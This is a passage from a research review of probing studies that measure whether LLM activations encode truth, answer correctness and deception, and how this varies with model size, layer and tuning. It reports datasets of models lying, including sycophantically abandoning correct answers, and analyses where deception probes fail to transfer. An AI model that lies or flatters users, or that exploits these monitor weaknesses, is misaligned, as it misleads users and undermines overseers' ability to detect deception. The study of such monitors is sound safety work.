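| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 of 80 | 0.41 | 5 | 6 |

Within Llama-2, the improvement comes between 7B and 13B, where Marks and Tegmark also found most of theirs. The researchers link the trend to general capability, which fits the results better than size does. Llama-3.1-8B ties with the larger Llama-2-13B. In their tests, Mistral-7B succeeded on four topics and Llama-2-7B on none, although the two models have the same number of layers and almost the same number of parameters.

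The success criterion is so lenient that a score of 0.58 on a negated topic would have met it. As a control, the researchers replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes on its activations for animal statements. A mass-mean probe still scored 0.58 on held-out statements, although the random weights contained no information about animals. The difference between five topics and six could therefore easily be noise.

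The choice of layer is a bigger problem. The researchers picked the layer where true and false activations were farthest apart relative to their scatter, 33% to 41% of the way through each model. For city statements in Llama-3.1-8B and LLaMA-2-13B, the axes for affirmative and negated statements are at right angles near that depth, so a probe would do much better a few layers later.

So the table may reflect how early each model's general direction becomes dominant, rather than whether it ever does. The result for Llama-2-7B is the most doubtful because its separation ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish translations, so the researchers had little reason to choose layer 12 over a later layer for the other five topics.

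Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of four models, from 2.1 to 8.9 billion parameters, and found consistently strong transfer among single facts, negated facts and conjunctions in all of them. This suggests that even small models can have a truth direction that covers several kinds of simple statement. Gemma-2-2b has less than a third of Llama-2-7B's parameters, yet it has a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. All of the statements were about cities, though, so transfer could still fail on other topics.

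*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also includes a test that avoids the polarity problem. The researchers trained probes on affirmative and negated statements from all six topics together, then tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to both kinds of pair, though they did worse on "or" statements for three topics. Across the other models, scores again rose with capability. The facts in the pairs were already in the training data, so the test measures how well the probes handle logic, not new knowledge. The results are fairly good evidence that more capable models represent the truth of combined statements more clearly, or more similarly to the truth of simple ones.

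### Counting tasks

In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, truth directions did not generalize better across counting statements in larger models. The poor transfer from two-city to five-city lists in Llama-3.1-8B also appears in their other three models, regardless of size or family.

The largest model in the paper has only about four times as many parameters as the smallest, and the paper acknowledges that the result might not hold in larger models. A much larger model might also count the cities more reliably, which is necessary for testing whether it represents correct counts along the same direction as correct facts.

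### Five types of truth in an 8B and a 70B model

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* covers a wider range of statements. The main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five types of truth:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
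| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether a described action is wrong |

Each of the first four types has about 1,200 statements, generated with Gemini 3 Pro and then filtered by hand. Some false versions add "not", some change a number and some substitute a wrong name, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting one kind of edit. The ethical items come from an existing dataset.

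Two further datasets concern lying. In the sycophantic lying dataset, the model first answers a science question on its own, then gets the same question from a user who claims to be an expert and proposes an answer. Abandoning its original answer for the user's counts as a lie. In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

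Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset, and probes trained on one type of truth worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But probes trained on the types of truth scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets.

The expectation-inverted data labels true statements as dishonest, so a probe that tracked only factual truth would have an AUROC near 0. A probe that tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected would score near 1. The actual score was 0.55, so the prompt seems to change the activations in a way that the ordinary truth direction doesn't follow.

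The researchers then trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one of them. They conclude that failed transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that the model lacks a direction that works for both. The training data determine which mixture of general and narrow directions a probe picks up, so a probe trained on one dataset may have picked up a different direction.

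Model size makes little difference to this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B reportedly shows similar transfer among the types of truth and similar failures on the lying datasets. In a separate comparison, probes trained on types of truth transferred to sycophantic lying only slightly better in the 70B model (0.62) than in the 8B model (0.59), and equally well in the base versions of both (0.74). The comparison doesn't include models smaller than 8B, so most of the improvement with size could occur below that point.

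### Is the general direction one feature or several?

A probe that works on every dataset it was trained on need not have found a feature that the datasets share. Suppose there are $K$ kinds of statement, and that going from false to true moves the activation for kind $k$ by $\delta u_k$, where the directions $u_1, \dots, u_K$ have length 1 and are all perpendicular. Nothing is shared in this case. But the sum $w = u_1 + \dots + u_K$ satisfies

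$$w \cdot (\delta u_k) = \delta \quad \text{for every } k$$

so it separates true from false for all $K$ kinds. The price is extra noise. Because $w$ has length $\sqrt{K}$, random scatter affects its scores $\sqrt{K}$ times as much as it would for a single $u_k$. With seven kinds, the gap between true and false is about 2.6 times smaller relative to the scatter, which a strong signal can easily survive.

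If a new kind of statement had its own perpendicular direction, the gap would be zero. A sum of narrow directions therefore fails on kinds of statement it was not trained on, while a shared feature should still work.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) ran this test for answer correctness in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Phi-4-mini on seven sets of questions. Probes transferred among three sets that mostly require recalling general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). They did not transfer well between these sets and the biology questions or the two sets of arithmetic problems.

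When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six sets and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A weighted combination of the six sets' separate probes also did worse, even though they used the seventh set's labels to choose how much weight to give each probe. A probe trained on all seven sets did nearly as well as the probes trained on each set separately, and about as well as a probe made by adding up those seven probes' weights.

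A sum of perpendicular directions would behave this way, so this study and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, joint training gives a direction that works on all the training sets. One study describes it as a general truth direction, and the other as a sum of several unrelated directions.

A shared feature is more plausible for statement truth, because probes trained on one type of truth worked on the other four, which unrelated directions can't explain. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained only on simple statements also worked on questions and answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they had a higher AUROC on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. Filtering the model's TriviaQA answers with one of the probes trained on simple statements kept about 80% of the answers and raised the share that were correct from 55% to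 64%.

Training probes on more varied data may explain some of the difference. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized well.

The spectrum hypothesis paper also looked for narrow directions in the same model. It trained a probe on all domains, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. It then trained a separate probe for each domain on what remained. These probes were highly accurate on their own domain but near chance on the others, so the 70B model contains narrow directions in addition to any general ones.

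The narrow directions may matter more to the model's answers than the general direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting activations along narrow directions increased the difference in log probability between correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while shifting them along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which suits the factual directions. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of narrow ones, useful for detecting falsehoods but not for steering the model.

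A joint probe could improve with model size even if the representation of truth became no more general, because wider residual streams have room for more perpendicular directions. It would be fairer to train a probe on many kinds of statement and test it on a kind left out of training, at several model sizes within one family. Neither Azizian and colleagues nor the spectrum study reports that comparison.

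### Why the angle between probes is a poor guide

Azizian and colleagues also compared the probes' directions using the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 if two probes point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of question sets. Cosine similarity correlated only moderately (0.59) with how well probes transferred, accounting for about 35% of the variation.

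*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* traces this weak link to the measure. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along thousands of others. Probe weights in those quiet directions barely affect any score, but they count fully towards the cosine. The researchers instead weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

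Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, suppose the activations have two coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is −0.92, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted version is 0.995, because almost all the variation lies along the first coordinate, where the probes agree. They would rank nearly every pair of test items in the same order.

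Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in probe transfer ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The cosine was near zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, even though probes transfer between those two with an AUROC of 0.99.

The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Its numerator is the covariance of those scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so a probe that agrees with it must also be accurate. The weighted similarity describes transfer well, but it doesn't explain why some domains share a direction. It is useful here mainly because it shows that probes with nearly perpendicular weights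 can still transfer well. Azizian and colleagues also measured transfer directly, so their main result doesn't depend on the cosine.

Cosines are also hard to compare across model sizes. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for a width of 2,048 and 0.011 for 8,192. Smaller cosines in a larger model could therefore be due to its width alone.

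In *Correctness Is a Direction*, the cosines between directions for correct answers on three kinds of question show no clear trend with size among small models. The directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with cosines below 0.15, but partly aligned in the slightly larger Gemma-2-2B. A direction from school science questions transferred to related exam subjects, where it beat the model's own answer probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points, but it failed on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

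### Three kinds of deception from 1B to 27B

Kumar also tested whether the probes on the four Gemma 3 models transfer among the three deception datasets (factual questions, roleplay and contradicted beliefs), each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive responses. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of different datasets, with the training dataset named first. The last column is the average of the six scores.

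| Model | Questions → roleplay | Questions → beliefs | Roleplay → questions | Roleplay → beliefs | Beliefs → questions | Beliefs → roleplay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | .572 | .217 | .567 | .797 | .533 | .503 | .532 |
| 4B | .512 | .215 | .874 | .854 | .327 | .488 | .545 |
| 12B | .443 | .753 | .859 | .433 | .442 | .520 | .575 |
| 27B | .460 | .147 | .774 | .222 | .402 | .502 | .418 |

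Transfer does not improve steadily with size, and the 27B model has the lowest average. (Kumar elsewhere reports higher averages that don't match these scores, 0.711 for 12B and 0.602 for 27B, but 27B is still lower.) To test whether the choice of layer explained these results, Kumar retrained the two larger models' probes at the best layer for the test dataset. Average transfer fell slightly.

The table doesn't really support Kumar's conclusion that kinds of deception have less in common in larger models. If two kinds had nothing in common, the AUROC would be near 0.5, but two of the 27B scores are 0.147 and 0.222, so those probes are informative but reversed. After flipping every score below 0.5, so that 0.147 becomes 0.853, the averages from the smallest model to the largest are 0.626, 0.702, 0.636 and 0.674, which show no trend.

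All three datasets also rely on prompts to produce honest and deceptive answers, so the probes on factual questions may be detecting the system prompt instead of deception. There is no reason to expect a probe that detects "deliberately give a false answer" to work on a roleplay scenario with a different prompt, even if the model represents both as deceptive. The table is therefore good evidence that these probes don't transfer better in larger models, but weak evidence about whether the models have a general representation of deception.

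### Do larger models lose the signal faster when the wording changes?

A truth direction could cover many topics and still depend on statements being phrased in the usual way. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests this by adding typos or stray punctuation to statements, negating them, rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. The researchers trained new probes on each altered version, so they tested whether true and false statements remain separable after the change, not whether a probe trained on the original wording transfers.

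They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. They then fitted a line to the AUROC as a function of average perplexity. A more negative slope means that the signal fades faster as the wording gets stranger. These slopes are for a probe with hidden layers:

| Model | Simple true/false statements | MMLU questions with answers |
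|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −1.66 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |

In Llama, the 70B model is by far the least robust, the opposite of what one would expect if truth representations became more general with size. The researchers suggest that scale may worsen robustness. Results from the other two families are inconclusive. The larger OLMo 2 model is slightly more robust than the smaller one, the larger Gemma 3 model is slightly less so, and most of these differences are within the margins of error. When the researchers instead asked the models whether each statement was correct, larger Llama models were slightly more robust. They left Llama-3.2-1B out of the comparison because its AUROC on the original statements was only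 0.59, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the larger models, so it had little room to fall.

The result for the 70B model could come from the choice of layers. The study tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last, and kept whichever performed best on the original wording. In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, these cover the second half fairly evenly. In the 70B model, which has 80, they skip everything between 35% and about 90% of the depth. That gap includes layer 33, which both *Probing the Geometry of Truth* and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* chose for their 70B models. The 70B probes may have relied on early layers that are more sensitive to spelling and word order.

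The units of the slope could also exaggerate the effect of size. The researchers describe the slopes as standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't be below −1. If the slopes still depend on the units of perplexity, a model whose perplexity rises less on altered text will have a steeper slope for the same loss in AUROC. For example, if typos lower the AUROC by 0.1 in two models but raise perplexity by 100 in one and by 25 in the other, the second slope is four times as steep. Comparing the loss in AUROC for each alteration would avoid this problem.

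In Llama-3.1-8B, translating statements noticeably reduced the AUROC of truth probes, even though it didn't make the text less probable under the model. But negation had almost no effect on probes trained on the negated statements.

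## Does the best layer move with model size or family?

The best layer for a truth probe does not move in a consistent direction as models grow. Within one family and on the same task, the larger model's best layer is sometimes slightly later and sometimes clearly earlier than the smaller model's. Family may matter more than size, since the best layer tends to be later in Qwen models than in Llama and Mistral models on the same data. Many published best layers are also nearly arbitrary, because probes at several layers of a model often score almost equally well.

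### Two studies that measure many layers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, probed 16 models from four families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They object that a two-class probe must classify every statement as true or false, even one about something the model has never encountered. They therefore added a third class, "neither", for statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their three datasets cover city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. Each has about 7,000 to 8,500 statements, roughly half of them negated.

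Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe takes every token of a statement as input, not only the last. A first classifier finds the tokens that best indicate the label, and the method keeps only those from the part of the statement that determines whether it is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It then trains a linear classifier for each of the three classes on these tokens and converts the three scores into probabilities. They score the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. Their best layer is therefore the one where the probe best distinguishes all three classes, which might not be the one where it best separates true from false.

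*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares ten depths in one model from each of three families. For truth, it tests whether a probe can tell true answers from false ones when they are attached to TruthfulQA questions, using 2,938 held-out answers. For answer correctness, it uses 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. The probe is applied at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, and predicts whether any of six attempts will be correct. Both tests use mass-mean probes with an adjustable covariance correction, and the reported score is the best of six settings at each depth.

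The table compares these results with those of other studies. For Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, it includes only base models and gives ranges across the three datasets. Relative depths follow each study's own convention, and these conventions differ by about one layer because some researchers count layers from 0.

| Study | Model | Layers | Layer | Relative depth | Label | How the layer was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
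| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 15 | 0.38 | Statement truth | Chosen by patching |
| *Truth is Universal* | Llama-3-8B | 32 | 12 | 0.38 | Statement truth | Chosen by separation ratio |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 33 | 0.41 | Statement truth, lying | Chosen |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 10 | 0.37 | Statement truth | Measured peak |
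| | Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13–16 | 0.42–0.52 | Statement truth | Measured peak |
| | Mistral-7B | 32 | 13–17 | 0.42–0.55 | Statement truth | Measured peak |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 16–19 | 0.59–0.70 | Statement truth | Measured peak |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 21–28 | 0.45–0.60 | Statement truth | Measured peak |
| | Gemma-7B | 28 | 14–20 | 0.52–0.74 | Statement truth | Measured peak |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 17–21 | 0.41–0.51 | Statement truth | Measured peak |
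| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 | Truth of a given answer | Best of ten depths |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 | Truth of a given answer | Best of ten depths |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 24 | 0.50 | Truth of a given answer | Best of ten depths |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 28 | 0.88 | Answer correctness | Best of ten depths |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 0.56 | Answer correctness | Best of ten depths |
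| | Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 24 | 0.50 | Answer correctness | Best of ten depths |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 13 | 0.50 | Deception | Median measured peak |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6 | 0.18 | Deception | Median measured peak |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | Deception | Median measured peak |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 26 | 0.42 | Deception | Median measured peak |
| Boxo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | 28–48 | – | about 0.67 | Deception | Peak in a plot |

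The first three layers are close together, at 0.38 to 0.41, even though the models range from 8 to 70 billion parameters. This doesn't show that probe scores peak there, since neither patching nor the separation ratio measures probe performance. A probe might score equally well or better ten layers later.

The layer count for Qwen2.5-14B also needs correcting. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list 38 layers, but one of their probes peaks at layer 42, and their relative depths imply 48 layers. Dividing by 38 would put the model's peak for city statements at a relative depth of about 0.74 instead of 0.60, which would reverse the comparison with the 7B model.

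Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote in the 2025 version of their abstract that the signal is often concentrated in the third quarter of a model's depth. The 2026 version omits this claim, and the newer results give it little support. "Near the middle" is a better description, since 24 of the 48 best layers (one for each of 16 models on each of three datasets) are in the second quarter, 22 are in the third and two are in the last.

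### Why a peak can be nearly arbitrary

Kumar's results for Gemma 3 look erratic as model size increases. Kumar estimated the peaks by bootstrapping, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data to show how much the result varies. The median peak is at 50% of the depth for the 1B model (95% interval 27% to 96%), 18% for 4B (3% to 94%), 65% for 12B (38% to 98%) and 42% for 27B (15% to 98%).

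If every layer were equally good, chance alone would determine which one scored best in each resample, and the interval would run from about 3% to 98% depth. The interval for the 4B model is almost that wide. Kumar uses the intervals to check Boxo and colleagues' finding that deception probes peak about two-thirds of the way through, and concludes that the data do not rule it out. But the data could rule out very little, because a shared peak at any relative depth from 38% to 94% would fit all four models' intervals.

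Changing the rule for selecting layers also moves the peaks. For the main results, Kumar excluded the first 30% of each model's layers to avoid signals directly from the system prompt. The best layer of the 4B model then moves from 18% to 97% of the depth. For the 1B model, the best layer becomes layer 8 of 26, the first the rule allows.

The scores explain this instability. At the best layers, AUROC is between 0.998 and 1.000, measured on 400 test items. A standard approximation gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ with $n_1$ items in one class and $n_0$ in the other:

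$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

With $A = 0.998$ and 200 items in each class, the standard error is about 0.0022. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so another layer could score at most 0.002 higher, which is less than one standard error. (Kumar's bootstrap interval for the 4B model, 0.996 to 1.0, implies a smaller standard error of about 0.001.) Comparing two layers on the same items removes some of the noise, but even if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula implies a standard error of about 0.001 for the difference, so only a perfect or almost perfect layer would be clearly better.

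The 400 items form 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer, so an AUROC of 0.998 means that the probe misorders 80 pairs. A single deceptive answer ranked on the wrong side of 80 honest ones could account for all of these, so one unusual answer could determine which layer scores best.

The near-perfect scores probably come from the task, since Kumar's probes may be detecting the system prompt, which may be possible at almost any depth. Easy factual statements also produce near-perfect scores. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested four Llama models of about 8 billion parameters, two of them further trained on medical text. On city statements, the models' best layers are 13, 14, 16 and 28 out of 32, each with an MCC of at least 0.99. The best layer varies over about half of the network, while the score hardly changes.

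### Better summaries than the peak

A more stable summary is the first layer that comes close to the best score. If $s(\ell)$ is the score at layer $\ell$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin, this layer is

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : s(\ell) \ge \max_k s(k) - \varepsilon\}$$

The margin should be at least as large as the noise in a comparison between two layers. The range of layers within the margin is the plateau, and the wider it is, the less the choice of layer matters. Two studies could use quite different layers on a wide plateau and still agree.

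Sadeghi and Becker's sweep has enough detail to try this. The table uses a margin of 0.01.

| Model | Label | Best AUROC | Peak depth | Depths within 0.01 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truth of a given answer | 0.960 | 0.44 | 0.38–0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Truth of a given answer | 0.966 | 0.50 | 0.44–0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Truth of a given answer | 0.971 | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer correctness | 0.921 | 0.88 | 0.38–0.88 |
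| Qwen3.5-9B | Answer correctness | 0.948 | 0.56 | 0.38–0.88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Answer correctness | 0.937 | 0.50 | 0.38–0.63 |

For answer correctness, all three models first come within 0.01 of their best score at the same relative depth, 0.38. The peak is much later in Llama (0.88) than in Gemma (0.50), but only because Llama's score rises slightly from 0.911 at layer 12 to 0.921 at layer 28, the deepest layer in the sweep. The probe may also partly be predicting whether the model will decline to answer, since the models reply "I don't know" to 68% to 92% of the questions labeled as having no correct answer.

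For the truth of a given answer, the plateaus are narrower, so the peaks locate the best layer more precisely. Llama's best layer, layer 14, scores 0.960 with a standard error of about 0.004. This is indistinguishable from layer 16 (0.959) but clearly better than layer 28 (0.937). The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the calculation treats all answers as independent even though each question contributes about seven. The sweep therefore places the peak in the middle of each network but does not identify an exact layer.

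Sadeghi and Becker also trained probes to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. These peaked at 0.44 to 0.56 of the depth, almost the same depth as the truth probes, so the middle layers are not special to truth. They could be where a model represents the meaning of a text most clearly in general. Studies of model size should include an unrelated label like this one, because if both peaks shifted with size, that would be little evidence about truth in particular.

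The layer where probes transfer best is another useful summary. Transfer scores are usually further from perfect than in-domain scores, so differences between layers are easier to see. For example, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes trained on city statements have an average MCC of 0.96 on other city statements but only 0.62 on statements about medicines. Transfer scores can also show changes across layers that in-domain scores miss. Poulis and colleagues' probes classified simple city statements almost perfectly several layers before they transferred to negated ones.

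Researchers can also measure where the direction affects the model's answers most. Sadeghi and Becker added the difference between the mean true and mean false activations at each depth, with a step proportional to the length of the activation. They then measured how much this raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to that of the most likely wrong one. The effect peaks much more sharply than the probe score. In Llama it is largest at layer 10 (0.455) and falls to 0.117 by layer 18 and 0.011 by layer 28, where the probe's AUROC is still 0.937. In Gemma it falls from 0.561 at layer 21 to 0.046 at layer 27.

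The largest effects come at relative depths of 0.31 in Llama and 0.44 in Qwen and Gemma. These are near the layer Marks and Tegmark found by patching in LLaMA-2-13B, at 0.38. This agreement is more meaningful than one between nearly flat probe curves. Part of the decline in later layers is expected, because a change there has fewer layers left to influence. The measure shows where the direction can still affect the model's output, while a probe may detect the same information many layers later.

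### What depth is best for detecting deception?

Boxo and colleagues report that probe accuracy in their Qwen2.5 models is close to 50% in early layers, peaks in the middle layers and declines slightly near the end. They put the peak at about two-thirds of the depth for every model size. Accuracy in the larger models peaks well below 100%, so these peaks should be better defined than Kumar's. The peak for the 1.5B models is much less informative, because noise can easily decide which layer scores highest when accuracy is near chance.

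A peak two-thirds of the way through the layers is later than most of the peaks for statement truth, but the task is very different. The probe is applied to the end of a persuasive argument about an exam question, and harder tasks tend to become readable in later layers. Any difference between this peak and the one at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B would therefore mostly reflect the difference in tasks.

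Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested deception probes at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, 20% and 66%, and chose the deeper one because of Boxo and colleagues' result. Two depths are too few to locate a peak, but their results show how the comparison between early and late layers depends on the test data. They trained the probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four other kinds of deception. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic regression probes.

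| Kind of deception | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the dataset, with deeper layers better for the first two kinds and the early layer better for the two involving harm. The scores below 0.5 complicate this, because flipping the probe's sign turns an AUROC of 0.31 into 0.69, which is higher than 0.64. The deeper layer may therefore contain at least as much usable information about wrong answers in harmful contexts. The layers differ in whether the direction learned from other lies points the right way.

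Their control probes support this reading. These were trained and tested within each dataset, on activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. They scored 1.00 at both depths on the first two kinds of deception. On the other two, scores rose from 0.75 to 0.82 and from 0.94 to 0.95 at the deeper layer. Depth therefore affects transfer more than whether the activations contain the signal, and any claim about a "best layer for deception" has to specify both the training lies and the test lies.

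### Does size move the peak when the task stays the same?

The best way to test the effect of size with these data is to compare two models from the same family, using the same dataset and probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's results allow this comparison for Llama and Qwen2.5, and the relationship between size and best layer differs between the two families.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
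|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Uses of medicines | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Word definitions | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

On every dataset, the peak is later in the larger Llama model and earlier in the larger Qwen model. The instruction-tuned versions follow the same pattern except in one Llama case, though most of the differences between the two instruction-tuned Llama models are smaller than one layer.

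The shift is larger in Qwen, at 0.10 to 0.16 of the depth across base and instruction-tuned versions. The 14B model has 20 more layers than the 7B model. If recognizing truth took a fixed number of layers, the 14B base model's peaks would stay at layers 16 to 19, as in the 7B base model. If the larger model stretched the same computation over its whole depth, as Csordás and colleagues' results suggest for models in general, its peaks would move to about layers 28 to 33. The actual peaks are in between, at layers 21 to 28, so the signal peaks at a later layer in the larger model but at a smaller fraction of its depth.

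Even this shift depends on the probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested a mean-difference probe, which reads only the last token and labels a statement "neither" when it can't assign it to one of the other two classes. With this probe, the base 14B model peaks earlier than the 7B model on city statements (0.68 against 0.81), but later on medicines (0.89 against 0.85) and word definitions (0.62 against 0.52). A real change in where the model represents truth should appear more consistently across methods, although this probe is much less accurate.

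Other comparisons with a fixed label show no trend. Kumar's four peaks for Gemma 3 move up and down as size increases and have very wide intervals. Boxo and colleagues report the same two-thirds figure from 1.5B to 14B. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the layers with the clearest separation stay within a narrow range of relative depth in base Llama models from 7B to 70B. That comparison covers the widest range of sizes and suggests that the signal's location scales roughly with network depth.

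### Does family matter more?

Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B all have 28 layers, so their best layers can be compared without choosing between absolute and relative depth. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's results for the base models, Llama peaks at layer 10 on all three datasets, Qwen at layers 16 to 19 and Gemma at layers 14 to 20. The gaps between these models are mostly larger than the differences in relative depth between sizes within a family, but the Llama model is also less than half the size of the other two.

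Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are closer in size, and both have 32 layers. Their peaks are almost identical, at layers 16 and 17 for cities and layer 13 in both models for medicines and word definitions. Qwen2.5-7B is about as large and has four fewer layers, yet it peaks three layers later than both on medicines and word definitions. Sadeghi and Becker's sweep shows a similar pattern with a different generation of Qwen. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, like Llama-3.1-8B, and both its peak and the start of its plateau come two layers later, though the difference between the peaks is within the noise.

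In *How Context Shapes Truth*, the layer where the truth directions with and without context are closest is later in small Qwen and SmolLM models than in larger Llama and Mistral models. Size could explain this difference, but so could architecture or training data, because Llama and Mistral also peak at earlier layers than Qwen when the models are about the same size. Testing several sizes of Qwen on a task where no layer scores close to 1 would help separate the two explanations.

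## What do instruction tuning and prompts change?

Instruction tuning barely changes the direction that separates true from false statements of simple facts, but both tuning and the wording of the prompt change how well that direction works on other kinds of statement. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is the best way to isolate the effect of tuning, because the two have the same parameter count, number of layers and width. The difference between them shows how much error tuning could introduce into a comparison of two model sizes when only one of the models is instruction-tuned.

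### Does a base model's truth direction work after tuning?

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took truth directions from the base model Llama-3.1-8B and used them in two tuned versions, the finished Instruct model and one that had only supervised fine-tuning (training on example instructions and answers). They gave each model two true and two false statements with labels, followed by a new statement, and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers "TRUE" or "FALSE". They computed each direction as a difference of means from five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

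They also added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, to see whether the answer flipped. For false statements, the effect is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde P^- - P^-}{1 - P^-}$$

where $P^-$ is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before the intervention and $\tilde P^-$ is the average after it. An effect of 1 means that the model becomes certain of the opposite answer. This is stricter than Marks and Tegmark's measure, which gives 1 once false statements reach the average of true ones. If false statements move from −0.4 to 0.6 and true ones average 0.6, Marks and Tegmark's measure is 1 but this one is only 0.71.

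| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model | Effect of Instruct direction on Instruct model | Effect of base direction on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
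| Chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

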